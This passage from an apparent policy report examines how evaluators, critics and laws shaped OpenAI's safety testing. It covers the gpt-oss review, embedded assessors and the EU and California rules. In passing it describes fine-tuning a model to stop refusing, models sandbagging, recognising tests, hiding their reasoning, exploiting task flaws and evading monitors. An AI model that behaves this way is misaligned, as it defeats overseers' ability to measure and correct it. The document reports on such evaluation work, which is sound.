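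The nearest known case concerns a feature, the "adult mode" that Adler had criticised. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reported that OpenAI delayed it twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026, after objections from staff, advisers and investors. The advisers had warned of emotional dependency, and the system for detecting minors had a 12 per cent error rate, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Rollout Amid Internal Pushback and Tech Issues*. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding.

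Those reasons resemble the May 2025 rule, since people's judgement about emotional harm counted against a product that the chief executive wanted. But OpenAI is not known to have invoked the rule. It also closed its video app Sora in the same week, so it may have been cutting back on side projects anyway. The internal objections are documented, but the influence of Adler's essay, which made a similar argument five months earlier, is plausible at most.

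## Recommendations from outside evaluators

The best-documented case of outsiders changing OpenAI's preparedness work is the outside review of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and modify. Before releasing the model in August 2025, OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio (a biosecurity group) and Daniel Kang (a safety expert) to look for weaknesses in how it had tested the model for severe harm. OpenAI and METR have both published accounts of what the reviewers recommended and what OpenAI did in response.

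### Playing the attacker

OpenAI can add safeguards to a model later or withdraw it if the model runs on its own servers, but not once people have downloaded a copy. A skilled user can also fine-tune the copy (train it further on chosen examples) to remove its refusals or teach it something new. Tests of the model as released would therefore underestimate what it could do after fine-tuning.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned its own model as an attacker might. OpenAI did this even though it had removed a general promise to test fine-tuned models from its framework in April 2025. The team first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it stopped refusing. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and another in cybersecurity,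 using hacking competition puzzles. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the imagined attacker had technical skill, strong training infrastructure and a large computing budget.

The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had placed below the High threshold. The Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either area, and Wallace and colleagues wrote that the results contributed to the decision to release it. The method mattered a great deal because OpenAI could not have undone the release if the tests had underestimated the model.

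OpenAI asked the reviewers to check the experiment rather than repeat it. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that few organisations outside the major AI developers have the equipment and expertise to run such an experiment. The reviewers saw an early draft of the paper, details of the training data, and transcripts from a trial run on another model, o4-mini. They also had a one-hour question session with the researchers.

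### What METR was free to recommend

METR's summary lists the narrow rules that OpenAI set for the review. A recommendation had to concern additional tests or better "elicitation", which means drawing out everything a model can do. It also had to be relevant to catastrophic risk, and OpenAI had to be able to carry it out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. An earlier version also allowed suggestions about mitigations.

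These rules left out the largest question, whether OpenAI should release the model at all, and METR did not assess it. OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider attackers with more resources than its own definition allowed. The review would not have covered, for example, a biology start-up that retrained the model extensively and published the result for others to build on.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. This is its count of what OpenAI implemented:

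| Subject | Urgent recommendations implemented | All recommendations implemented |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 4 of 4 | 5 of 7 |
| Additional tests | 1 of 1 | 2 of 6 |
| Mitigations | None made | 0 of 1 |
| Other information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 3 |
| Total | 5 of 6 | 8 of 17 |

METR also reported that OpenAI counted 9 of the 17 recommendations as done. The difference is most likely due to the sixth urgent recommendation, which METR classified as only partly addressed and OpenAI may have counted as done.

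OpenAI's totals for all three reviewers are harder to reconcile with METR's. OpenAI counted 22 recommendations and said it had acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 urgent ones. If METR made 17 of the 22, the other two reviewers made five. Even if all five were urgent, adding METR's six urgent ones gives 11, one fewer than OpenAI counted. OpenAI or a reviewer must have split, merged or relabelled something. The discrepancy is small, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on the exact adoption rate, even though both sides kept records.

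OpenAI implemented five of METR's six urgent recommendations but only three of the other eleven. OpenAI may have followed METR's priorities, or METR may have marked as urgent what it thought OpenAI could realistically do. Several of the urgent items were also fairly easy to carry out. METR wanted OpenAI to spell out its assumptions about attackers with few resources, show how scores rose when the model had more computing power to answer with, and separate refusals from real failures.

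### One test that mattered more than the others

The research organisation FutureHouse created ProtocolQA, a set of questions about laboratory procedures. Each question introduces an error into a published procedure, describes the failed result, and asks how to fix the procedure. OpenAI had turned 108 of the multiple-choice questions into harder ones that require a written answer.

METR concentrated on ProtocolQA because it was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which o3 had not already beaten the expert baseline. A wrong score on it could therefore affect whether OpenAI considered a model High.

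METR asked for extra checks on the test's reliability. An earlier version of the test had overestimated how well models did, and OpenAI corrected it and reran all the models. METR also wanted OpenAI to fine-tune the model on material more like ProtocolQA, so OpenAI added artificial examples of procedures with deliberate errors.

Correcting the test would lower the score, while extra practice would tend to raise it, so a company that only wanted a reassuring result would have welcomed only the correction. After both changes, gpt-oss-120b still scored below the median expert, who got 42 per cent. OpenAI also added a new test based on procedures that are not available online, so that a model could not do well by having seen the answers. gpt-oss-120b scored below OpenAI's threshold on that test too.

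OpenAI listed these changes in its model card as responses to the reviewers' advice, and METR independently confirmed several of them. METR's count is lower than OpenAI's, which makes it especially credible, because the higher count would have made METR look more influential.

The reviewers' advice changed how OpenAI tested the model and improved the evidence that the Safety Advisory Group saw. Its effect on the release is less clear, because nobody has reported that the group would have reached a different conclusion without the reviewers.

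### The missing criteria for High

The urgent recommendation that OpenAI did not fully implement was to give and justify clear criteria for deciding when a model is High. METR wanted to know, for example, which expert baselines a model would have to exceed. OpenAI replied that it uses "a holistic process that includes eval results, threat models, available safeguards, and more". It also said it included ProtocolQA because the test measures the ability to detect errors, which its other tests could not measure.

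This is consistent with the Preparedness Framework, which tells OpenAI to use holistic judgement. But the mention of safeguards is odd, because OpenAI now judges them separately from capabilities.

METR raised the matter again after OpenAI published the paper. This time OpenAI answered that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology. Pre-registering a threshold means setting it before seeing the results, so that it can't be changed to fit them. But OpenAI did not disclose the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or the procedure it had followed, so outsiders cannot check that it kept to them.

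o3 beat the experts on three of four biology tests. If OpenAI requires a model to beat them on all four, a model with these results is below High and needs no special safeguards. If three are enough, the model is High and OpenAI must add safeguards before release. Without a published rule, OpenAI could choose between these thresholds after seeing the scores.

OpenAI has published part of what METR wanted. In the model card, it named the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, 36.4 per cent, as the "indicative threshold" for its new test. It has not published how it combines the results of several tests into one decision. METR accepted that fixed thresholds are awkward when a company keeps adding new tests. It proposed that OpenAI update the thresholds regularly and show them to the public or to outside reviewers before running any test that uses them.

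### The sentence METR had to remove

METR did the review under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its summary before publication. METR wrote that this process did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI had required one material edit.

The edit concerned the criteria for High. When discussing OpenAI's response to that recommendation, METR had mentioned differences between the published paper and the early draft. OpenAI considers drafts confidential and asked METR to remove the reference. METR could tell readers about the edit, but not what it had removed. The draft may have contained something revealing about the thresholds, or the differences may have been trivial.

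Contracted evaluators need a company's approval before they publish an account of what it refused to do, so failures may be harder to find in the published record than successes. The approval process did not remove all criticism, though. METR still published the unmet recommendation and its dissatisfaction with OpenAI's answer.

### From more time to more information

In April 2025, TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported that METR said it had less time to test o3 and o4-mini than it had for the earlier model o1. METR expected that more effort would have drawn better performance from the models. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

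The complaint about testing time had no clear result. In July, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), which was surveying AI companies, that outside assessors had received early versions of o3 as well as the final candidates for release, but it did not address how long they had to test them. More than a year later, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wrote in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that until recently evaluators had often tested only the final version, shortly before release.

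Since GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI has given outside evaluators more access by letting METR and Apollo Research read its models' reasoning traces, the intermediate text a model produces while working on a problem. A trace may show that a model has recognised a test or is deliberately doing badly, which the model's score would not reveal.

Reasoning traces are less useful if a developer has trained the model to make them look harmless, because the model may learn to hide its reasoning while still misbehaving. Evaluators therefore also need to know how the model was trained. When METR assessed GPT-5 and later GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it relied partly on OpenAI's own statements about training pressures and expected capabilities, much of which it had to take on trust. The timing makes it plausible that METR's April remark encouraged OpenAI to share more, but METR had complained about time,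 so OpenAI's response of providing information did not closely match the complaint.

### The contracts, and what critics wanted instead

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with evaluators. The terms require evaluators to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing their research. Confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models, the evaluator's own work and the terms of the contract. OpenAI said it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It offers to pay all its evaluators, though some decline, and payment never depends on the results.

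OpenAI's publication of the excerpts let outsiders see the restrictions but did not loosen them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., January 2026) objected that AI developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of such assessments. The paper proposed four levels of assurance and described the lowest as the peak of current practice. It recommended that the leading companies soon move to the next level, at which auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word, and examine the whole company instead of one model. Its contributors included Steven Adler and staff from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory.

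One of these evaluators was already arranging something similar. METR (2025) had announced in November that it would partner with AI companies to periodically assess each company as a whole. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a first trial, in which companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, raw reasoning traces, and confidential information about how they used and monitored AI. OpenAI took part, which it could hardly have done if METR had not designed the exercise, so this is a documented case of an evaluator obtaining the access it had proposed. The companies still decided which confidential information METR could make public.

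### OpenAI's requests to the evaluators

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) advises people who test its models to state exactly what their test is meant to show, describe the software and budget the model had, and check for anything that could distort the score.

One of OpenAI's examples was METR's test of GPT-5.4. METR estimates the length of task, measured by how long it would take a human, that a model has a given chance of completing. Its estimate for GPT-5.4 fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after METR discounted successes that came from exploiting flaws in the tasks. Testing with too small a budget can have the opposite effect and make a model look less capable than it is. In a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute, raising the budget tenfold improved performance by up to 59 per cent, and performance was still rising at the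 highest budget.

OpenAI said it was giving evaluators specific guidance on getting the best performance from its models. The guidance addresses METR's earlier concern that its tests had not shown everything o3 could do, but it also benefits OpenAI. The company asked evaluators to include at least one baseline run through Codex, its own programming tool, and a test that understates its models' abilities harms its reputation as well as safety.

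The next month, METR (2026) received a Codex setup guide for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, along with raw reasoning traces and a "railfree" version of the model. The publication terms had hardly changed. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post. Legal review fits the purposes OpenAI gave in November, but why a communications team should approve an independent safety assessment is less clear.

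### The promise of employee-like access

For years, researchers had argued that testing a model only once it is finished is too late. Apollo Research cited several of these arguments, including one METR made in January 2025. A model can do harm inside the company before release, and the danger depends partly on the company's own monitoring, which outsiders can't judge by testing the model.

On 12 September 2026, some weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, Altman pledged that OpenAI would let independent evaluators work inside the company, with access like an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, traces this promise to a similar pledge that Anthropic had already made.

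Ten days later OpenAI set out in a document how it wanted such work to run. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the document named four areas for review and seven principles. OpenAI wanted outsiders to check its safety cases, including whether staff had kept to the conditions in them, and to attack its safeguards with "grey box" access, meaning some knowledge of how the safeguards work. Developers would have time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.

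Apollo Research publicly called for "employee-equivalent access" on 29 September, too late to have caused Altman's promise but in time to influence how OpenAI carried it out. The next day, Apollo warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that the assessments might accomplish little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced its first four "embedded" assessors.

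| Assessor | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures its monitors may have missed | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
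| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and manipulation | Six weeks from early December, without payment, with a public report |

The assessors will see much more than METR did in 2025. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the group will have access to at least one internal-only model, raw reasoning traces, documentation for safety cases, and many transcripts from training and testing. METR will be able to sample versions of a model from different stages of training, which answers the old objection that evaluators see only the finished product.

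The assessors' access is still well short of what Altman promised. Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and decides on any request for more access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said that employees often tell outside researchers what the researchers have missed. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they talk substantively.

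OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet existed for such assessments, that it expected to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. This is a reasonable defence of a trial, but Altman had not said his promise was a goal for a later phase. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and its choice of assessors, but noted that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling commitments under what he calls the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

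The publication terms have improved more clearly. OpenAI earlier had to approve the whole text, but now Transluce has editorial control of its report and OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material. Apollo Research said OpenAI may not request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain publicly how the conditions it worked under and any redactions limited its conclusions, a right it called essential in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

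Two restrictions could still keep important findings from the public. Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns in a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to confirm it. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although those models made embedded assessment seem necessary. The board's Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's findings in full.

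### Who brought the assessors in

In January, Brundage and colleagues had recommended on-site access to sensitive material, unredacted reports for company boards, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. OpenAI's protocols cover a secure on-site environment and cooling-off periods, and Transluce's full report will go to a committee of the board. Three matches this specific make influence plausible, but their paper drew on established practice in other industries, where OpenAI could have found the same ideas.

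The evidence is stronger for one smaller concession. OpenAI said it had preliminarily agreed to another METR assessment of its monitoring, and linked to a proposal that METR had published on 14 October. The connection between the proposal and OpenAI's decision is therefore documented, although OpenAI and METR may have discussed the plan before METR published it.

Evaluators had been making the same argument since at least early 2025, so their requests do not explain why the whole programme began in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's pledge and the break-in explain the timing better. Most likely, evaluators supplied the idea and much of the design, and the pledge and the break-in made OpenAI willing to use them.

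### Is private advice more effective?

The gpt-oss review suggests that private, technical and feasible advice from evaluators achieves more than public criticism. OpenAI implemented about half of METR's recommendations within weeks, while public critics have waited years for it to act on some of theirs.

But OpenAI restricted in advance what METR could recommend. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company adopts half of all easy requests and one in twenty hard ones, regardless of who makes them or how. Private reviewers, who may submit only easy requests, make 20, and the company adopts 10, or 50 per cent. Public critics make 20 easy requests and 60 hard ones, and the company adopts 10 easy and 3 hard, or about 16 per cent of the total. The private reviewers look about three times as effective, although privacy made no difference. The 14-day limit and the exclusion of the release decision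 would produce the same kind of gap.

METR's list offers a better comparison, because every item came from the same organisation by the same route. OpenAI implemented all four urgent requests about elicitation, which improved one experiment. The urgent request it did not fully implement was for criteria that would have limited its discretion over every later model. METR repeated that request after the paper came out and later described it in public, but still did not get the thresholds. Six urgent items are thin evidence, but they suggest that whether OpenAI implements a request depends more on how much it would constrain the company than on whether the request is private.

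The evidence on access to internal models supports the same conclusion, with some complications. METR obtained access by private agreement in early 2026, before the break-in and the public promises. The larger access programme began only after both, and OpenAI narrowed it in private negotiations. Public pressure may therefore make a company willing to grant access, while private negotiation determines how much.

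Evaluators also have a reason to ask for less than they want, because OpenAI decides whom to invite next time and an evaluator who loses access can't do the work. Adoption rates don't include requests that evaluators never make. Transluce's assessment should show part of this, because the group has promised to publish what access it requested during the trial, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how that affected its conclusions.

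## Criticisms that led to no visible change

OpenAI acted on about half of METR's recommendations for gpt-oss. A search for the influence of criticism will mostly find recommendations that were adopted, because a change usually produces a new rule or document and a refusal often leaves no record. Counting only the changes therefore overstates critics' influence.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that critics ask a company for 50 changes in a year. The company would have made 10 of them anyway, and the criticism persuades it to make two more. Someone who looks only at the 12 changes made will see that critics had asked for each one, and may credit them with all 12. Counting the 38 refusals gives a success rate of 24 per cent, which still overstates the effect of criticism because it includes the 10 changes the company would have made anyway. If the company also changes 20 per cent of similar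 practices that nobody criticises, criticism has raised the rate by only four percentage points.

The three cases below help to show what kinds of request OpenAI turns down. They are well-known criticisms of central parts of the framework, not a random sample, so they can't show how often criticism fails. Nobody can calculate that rate for OpenAI, because nobody has a full list of the criticisms. The cases also don't prove that the critics had no effect, since OpenAI may have changed something internally or decided against a further cut that it would otherwise have made.

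### Tests of fine-tuned models

In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI promised to test models in their "worst known case". For each kind of misuse, OpenAI would fine-tune a version of the model for that purpose, without safeguards, and test it alongside the base model. It would repeat the tests before, during and after training, including whenever the effective computing power behind a model had more than doubled.

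In the 2025 text, OpenAI no longer commits to testing fine-tuned versions of a model that customers can only prompt. It still promises to test a version that almost never refuses, with the best available software around it. Beyond that, the testing depends on how much access people will have to the model, and OpenAI's example is fine-tuning "if the weights will be released". OpenAI also lists letting customers fine-tune a model as a change that can require a new assessment.

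A model that doesn't refuse may still be much less capable than one trained for the task. For example, if the warning score on a test of laboratory skills were 40 per cent, a model without refusals might score 33 per cent, then 45 per cent after training on a few thousand laboratory problems. Under the 2023 promise, OpenAI would have measured the second score, but the 2025 text allows it to stop after the first.

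The narrower rule is reasonable for attackers who can only send prompts to a model on OpenAI's servers. They cannot retrain the model, so the 45 does not apply to them. A thief who stole the weights could retrain it, however. OpenAI requires its stricter controls against theft only for models that reach the High threshold. If its tests assume that nobody will steal the model, they may place the model below that threshold and leave it without those controls. OpenAI partly allows for this by treating any single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do.

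Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected within a day of the new framework's publication. Goldman and Kahn reported that he accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" by no longer requiring these tests, although he was "overall happy" to see an update. "Quietly" was fair, since none of the twelve items in OpenAI's change log mentions that it had dropped this commitment. The closest is the sixth, which describes the new passage on drawing out a model's abilities as "more detail".

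OpenAI had defended its practice a few days earlier, in reply to a Financial Times article of 11 April. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the newspaper reported that OpenAI had run the fine-tuned tests only on older, less capable models. Its safety report for o3-mini, for instance, gave a result for a fine-tuned GPT-4o but none for newer models. OpenAI replied that no standard requires methods such as fine-tuning, and that it follows best practices and documents them openly. That doesn't answer Adler's objection, because OpenAI had set the requirement itself in 2023. If the newspaper was right, OpenAI changed its promise to match its practice.

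By late 2026, OpenAI had not restored its promise to fine-tune models for testing. It did fine-tune gpt-oss as an attacker might, but it was releasing that model's weights, which is the case its 2025 text singles out. The framework that OpenAI wrote in May 2026 to meet its legal duties contains no commitment on fine-tuning, and in September OpenAI was still judging Astra by the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI may fine-tune some closed models for testing without having committed to it.

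### From months to days

The Financial Times article was mainly about testing time. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) relayed the claim of eight people familiar with the matter that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its models. Testers had had six months for GPT-4. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quoted a current tester who thought OpenAI should be getting more cautious, not less. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI pointed to the efficiency of automated tests.

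When a journalist raised the article again on 15 April, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the new Preparedness Framework, published that day. The spokesperson said the company's safety practices were still rigorous and suggested it was unfair to describe the testing as reduced. But a policy document is weak evidence of what OpenAI had done, which was the subject of the complaint. The framework also sets no minimum time for testing. If anything, it supports the complaint, since OpenAI wrote that it needed automated tests suited to "a faster cadence of model deployment".

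Days are a crude measure of testing effort. In 2026, OpenAI spent over 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time searching for universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6, which work on many different harmful requests. With 10,000 processors, that would take about three days. OpenAI said it tested the safeguards more intensively than for any earlier release, and that may well be true. But extra processors don't help a biologist who is probing the model by hand, or an outside group that is still learning how to get good results from it.

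Later evidence on testing time is mixed. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation of published dates, shows that METR received GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, four weeks before its release. METR worked actively on it for about three weeks, the longest documented period for any recent model in the compilation. If METR kept its access until the release, it had exactly 20 working days, the minimum appropriate for most evaluations under a new European code of practice. The Financial Times article could plausibly have encouraged OpenAI to allow more time, but so could the code, and OpenAI did not make four weeks a rule.

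In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute could not verify how well the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards worked. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objected that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release, and that companies are not obliged to listen to their testers. It is unclear whether more time would have solved the problem.

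Three months later, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that some testers were again getting days instead of weeks to test models. Researchers often had to share one connection to the model with other testers and soon hit its usage limits. These complaints covered the leading companies generally, so they don't establish how long OpenAI gave testers. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that the periods were short and access was limited because companies let testers in voluntarily, and that "you have to stay on their good side".

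More testing time before a release would not replace access inside the company. In its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR wrote that ordinary pre-release tests cannot establish whether models are learning to evade a company's monitoring. The embedded assessments, some of which last for months, partly meet the need for inside access. But neither of OpenAI's two frameworks sets a minimum time for testers to work with each new model.

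### Advice without a veto

Mowshowitz has criticised the Safety Advisory Group's lack of power since the first version of the framework. On his blog, thezvi, he listed four bodies that should each be able to stop a release: the preparedness team, the advisory group, the leadership and the board. In the 2025 version, OpenAI kept almost word for word the sentence denying the group any power to "filibuster".

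The 2025 text also moved slightly further from his proposal. In 2023 the leadership was to consult the board when appointing the group, and the board was to receive documents without asking for them. OpenAI dropped both provisions from the 2025 text, which gives the board "visibility into processes" and the right to require reports. OpenAI also specified that the leadership's final decisions include "accepting any residual risks".

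A veto for the group might achieve less than Mowshowitz hopes, because the chief executive or a delegate appoints its members for one-year terms and could replace anyone who used the veto. A single decision-maker can also act quickly, and the filibuster clause lets the leadership approve or halt a release without waiting for the group. However, OpenAI doesn't promise to publish the group's recommendations, so outsiders may not find out when the leadership overrules it.

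The arrangement was the same in May 2026, when OpenAI's framework again described the group's contribution as recommendations and referred readers to the 2025 text for details of how the company decides on deployments. Another of Mowshowitz's four bodies, the preparedness team, has become harder to identify. OpenAI denied disbanding it, but told Constantin's outlet that separate research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement report to its head of safety.

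### Does the framework guarantee anything?

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) systematically analyzes the complaint about authority. It uses affordance theory, which studies the actions that an object makes possible, easy or difficult for different people. Applied to a policy, the theory distinguishes provisions that "request" or "encourage" something, which people can work around, from those that "demand" or "refuse" it, which they cannot.

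"The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices" found that the framework contains many requests and no demands. The only refusal in the paper's tables is the filibuster clause, which prevents the advisory group from blocking the leadership. The paper therefore concludes that OpenAI requests tests for a small minority of AI risks, encourages the deployment of models with "Medium" capability for severe harm, and allows its chief executive to deploy more dangerous models.

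OpenAI's wording is often stronger than a request. It wrote that every covered model undergoes automated tests before deployment, and that High-capability models "must have" sufficient safeguards. Coggins and colleagues reply that the leadership can bypass these rules, and stress that the framework is materially just a PDF file. Being a PDF doesn't by itself make the framework unenforceable, since a contract is also only text, and courts enforce it. But only OpenAI's own board can enforce the framework against the leadership.

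The claim about the small minority of risks is based on a catalogue of 24 risk categories compiled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. OpenAI prioritises three of these for testing, and only parts of those three. The catalogue also includes environmental harm and the welfare of AI systems, so a policy about mass death or enormous economic damage would naturally omit much of it. OpenAI also tests for some of the other risks outside the framework, as the paper acknowledges.

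"Encourages" is too strong for OpenAI's treatment of Medium models. The 2023 version already permitted their deployment, and removing the level still permits it without promoting it. The paper's example, o1, also received its Medium ratings under the 2023 version.

The finding about the chief executive is the best supported, despite a factual error. Relying on a May 2024 announcement, the paper describes Altman as co-leading the board's Safety and Security Committee. He left the committee in September 2024, a year before the paper appeared. But he remained on the board, and the paper notes that the board had already tried and failed to hold him to account in 2023.

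The title is therefore strictly correct, because nothing in the framework guarantees that OpenAI will reduce a risk. The framework still has some use. OpenAI followed it, for example, when it treated ChatGPT agent as High. The paper examined only the framework document, not the decisions made under it. Its recommendations included less unilateral decision-making and guaranteed resources, time and independence for the advisory group. OpenAI's published policies contained none of these by late 2026.

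### What the refused demands have in common

OpenAI has accepted expensive and slow measures elsewhere, and a veto for the advisory group would add almost no expense or delay until someone used it. The simplest explanation, that OpenAI refuses whatever is expensive or slow, therefore does not fit well.

| Measure | Main burden | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned tests of every frontier model | Staff, data and computing power | Dropped in 2025 |
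| A minimum testing time | Delay | Not adopted |
| A veto for the advisory group | Loss of discretion | Not adopted |
| Pause in training, 2026 | Two weeks' delay to some training | Carried out |
| Monitoring of models that use tools, 2026 | About 20 per cent of the computing power monitored | Adopted |
| Alignment test before internal use, 2026 | Delay and some loss of discretion | Adopted for Astra |

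After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". In August 2026 its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

The idea that OpenAI refuses changes that would limit its discretion fits the refusals better, but it has exceptions too. Some of OpenAI's rules take decisions away from people who might prefer to carry on. In the system card for Astra, OpenAI described the alignment test as "blocking", so a bad result should keep the model out of internal use. OpenAI also expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert about it is false.

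The accepted and refused demands may differ in who sets the standard. OpenAI chose what counts as a failed alignment test or a serious alert, and it can revise both definitions. The refused demands would have set a fixed rule that outsiders could check, such as four weeks of testing, or given the advisory group the power to say no. METR's unmet request for clear criteria for High would also have set a fixed rule. This is a tendency at most, because OpenAI sometimes accepts rules that outsiders can check, including its promise to announce any use of the competitor clause.

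These cases also don't show whether OpenAI's response depended on the type of demand or on what prompted it. OpenAI adopted the burdensome measures of 2026 after a break-in and evidence that Astra might be Critical, whereas the demands it refused were backed mainly by criticism. It might also have agreed to a minimum testing time if a rushed test had led to a disaster.

OpenAI may also have rejected some of the demands on their merits. It said it narrowed the fine-tuned tests because testing should match the access an attacker will have, and it defended shorter testing by pointing to automation. It did not explain in either version of the Preparedness Framework why the advisory group should not have a veto.

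## Laws and codes as a cause of change

Governments can compel OpenAI to change its practices, while the critics who wanted tests of fine-tuned models, more testing time and a veto could not. Since January 2026, California has required OpenAI to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the company has also accepted a European code. These rules, rather than criticism, could well explain OpenAI's recent changes. They also help critics, because breaking a promise may now be illegal.

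### From promises to duties

OpenAI and fifteen other companies promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks. The promise was not legally binding, and OpenAI had published its first Preparedness Framework five months earlier.

The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe, and a Code of Practice describes one way to meet them. Independent experts wrote the code. They released the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) in March 2025, and the EU's AI Office published the final text on 10 July, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025). Companies can decline to sign the code, but they must still comply with the Act.

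California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) began as a narrower bill. Senator Scott Wiener expanded it to require transparency from the largest AI companies, as he announced in a press release of 9 July 2025, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. It became law on 29 September and took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with over $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to AGORA's copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

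*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out Europe's safety duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarised the four risks that every signatory must assess.

| Subject | EU code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary way of meeting a binding law | Binding |
| Framework | Unredacted copy to the AI Office | Published online, and the company must comply with it |
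| Changes to the framework | A change log explaining how and why | A public justification within 30 days of a material change |
| New models | Full risk assessment before the model goes on the market | Published summary of risk assessments, at release or earlier |
| Serious incidents | Tracking and reporting | Report to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
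| Risks covered | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation | Weapons of mass destruction, unsupervised cyberattacks and serious crimes, evasion of human control |

Neither set of rules specifies how much risk is acceptable. SB 53 requires companies to describe their thresholds and safeguards but lets them choose both. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, uses its title as the name for this approach, in which companies design their own practices and public bodies check their claims.

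### Changes that came before the law

OpenAI published the second version of the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, when California's SB 53 did not yet require a framework, so that version cannot have been an attempt to comply with the law. OpenAI could have anticipated the European code, whose third draft was a month old, but it credited Anthropic and Meta for parts of the text and did not credit any European draft. The Safety Evaluations Hub followed in May, and most of its tests covered everyday faults such as hallucination, which were not the subject of the California law or the European code.

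The companies' existing practices also influenced the law. The California Legislature wrote in SB 53 that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported enough. The law is therefore a better explanation for why OpenAI has to keep publishing a framework than for why it started.

SB 53 is a more likely cause of the regular publication of system cards in 2026. A card can serve as the report that the law requires with each new model. The law defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, so a company can't skip the report by arguing, as OpenAI did about GPT-4.1, that a model isn't among the most advanced. Outsiders don't know whether GPT-4.1 would have exceeded the threshold. But OpenAI usually published cards before the law required them, which suggests that the law mainly prevents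 lapses in an existing practice.

### A framework written for regulators

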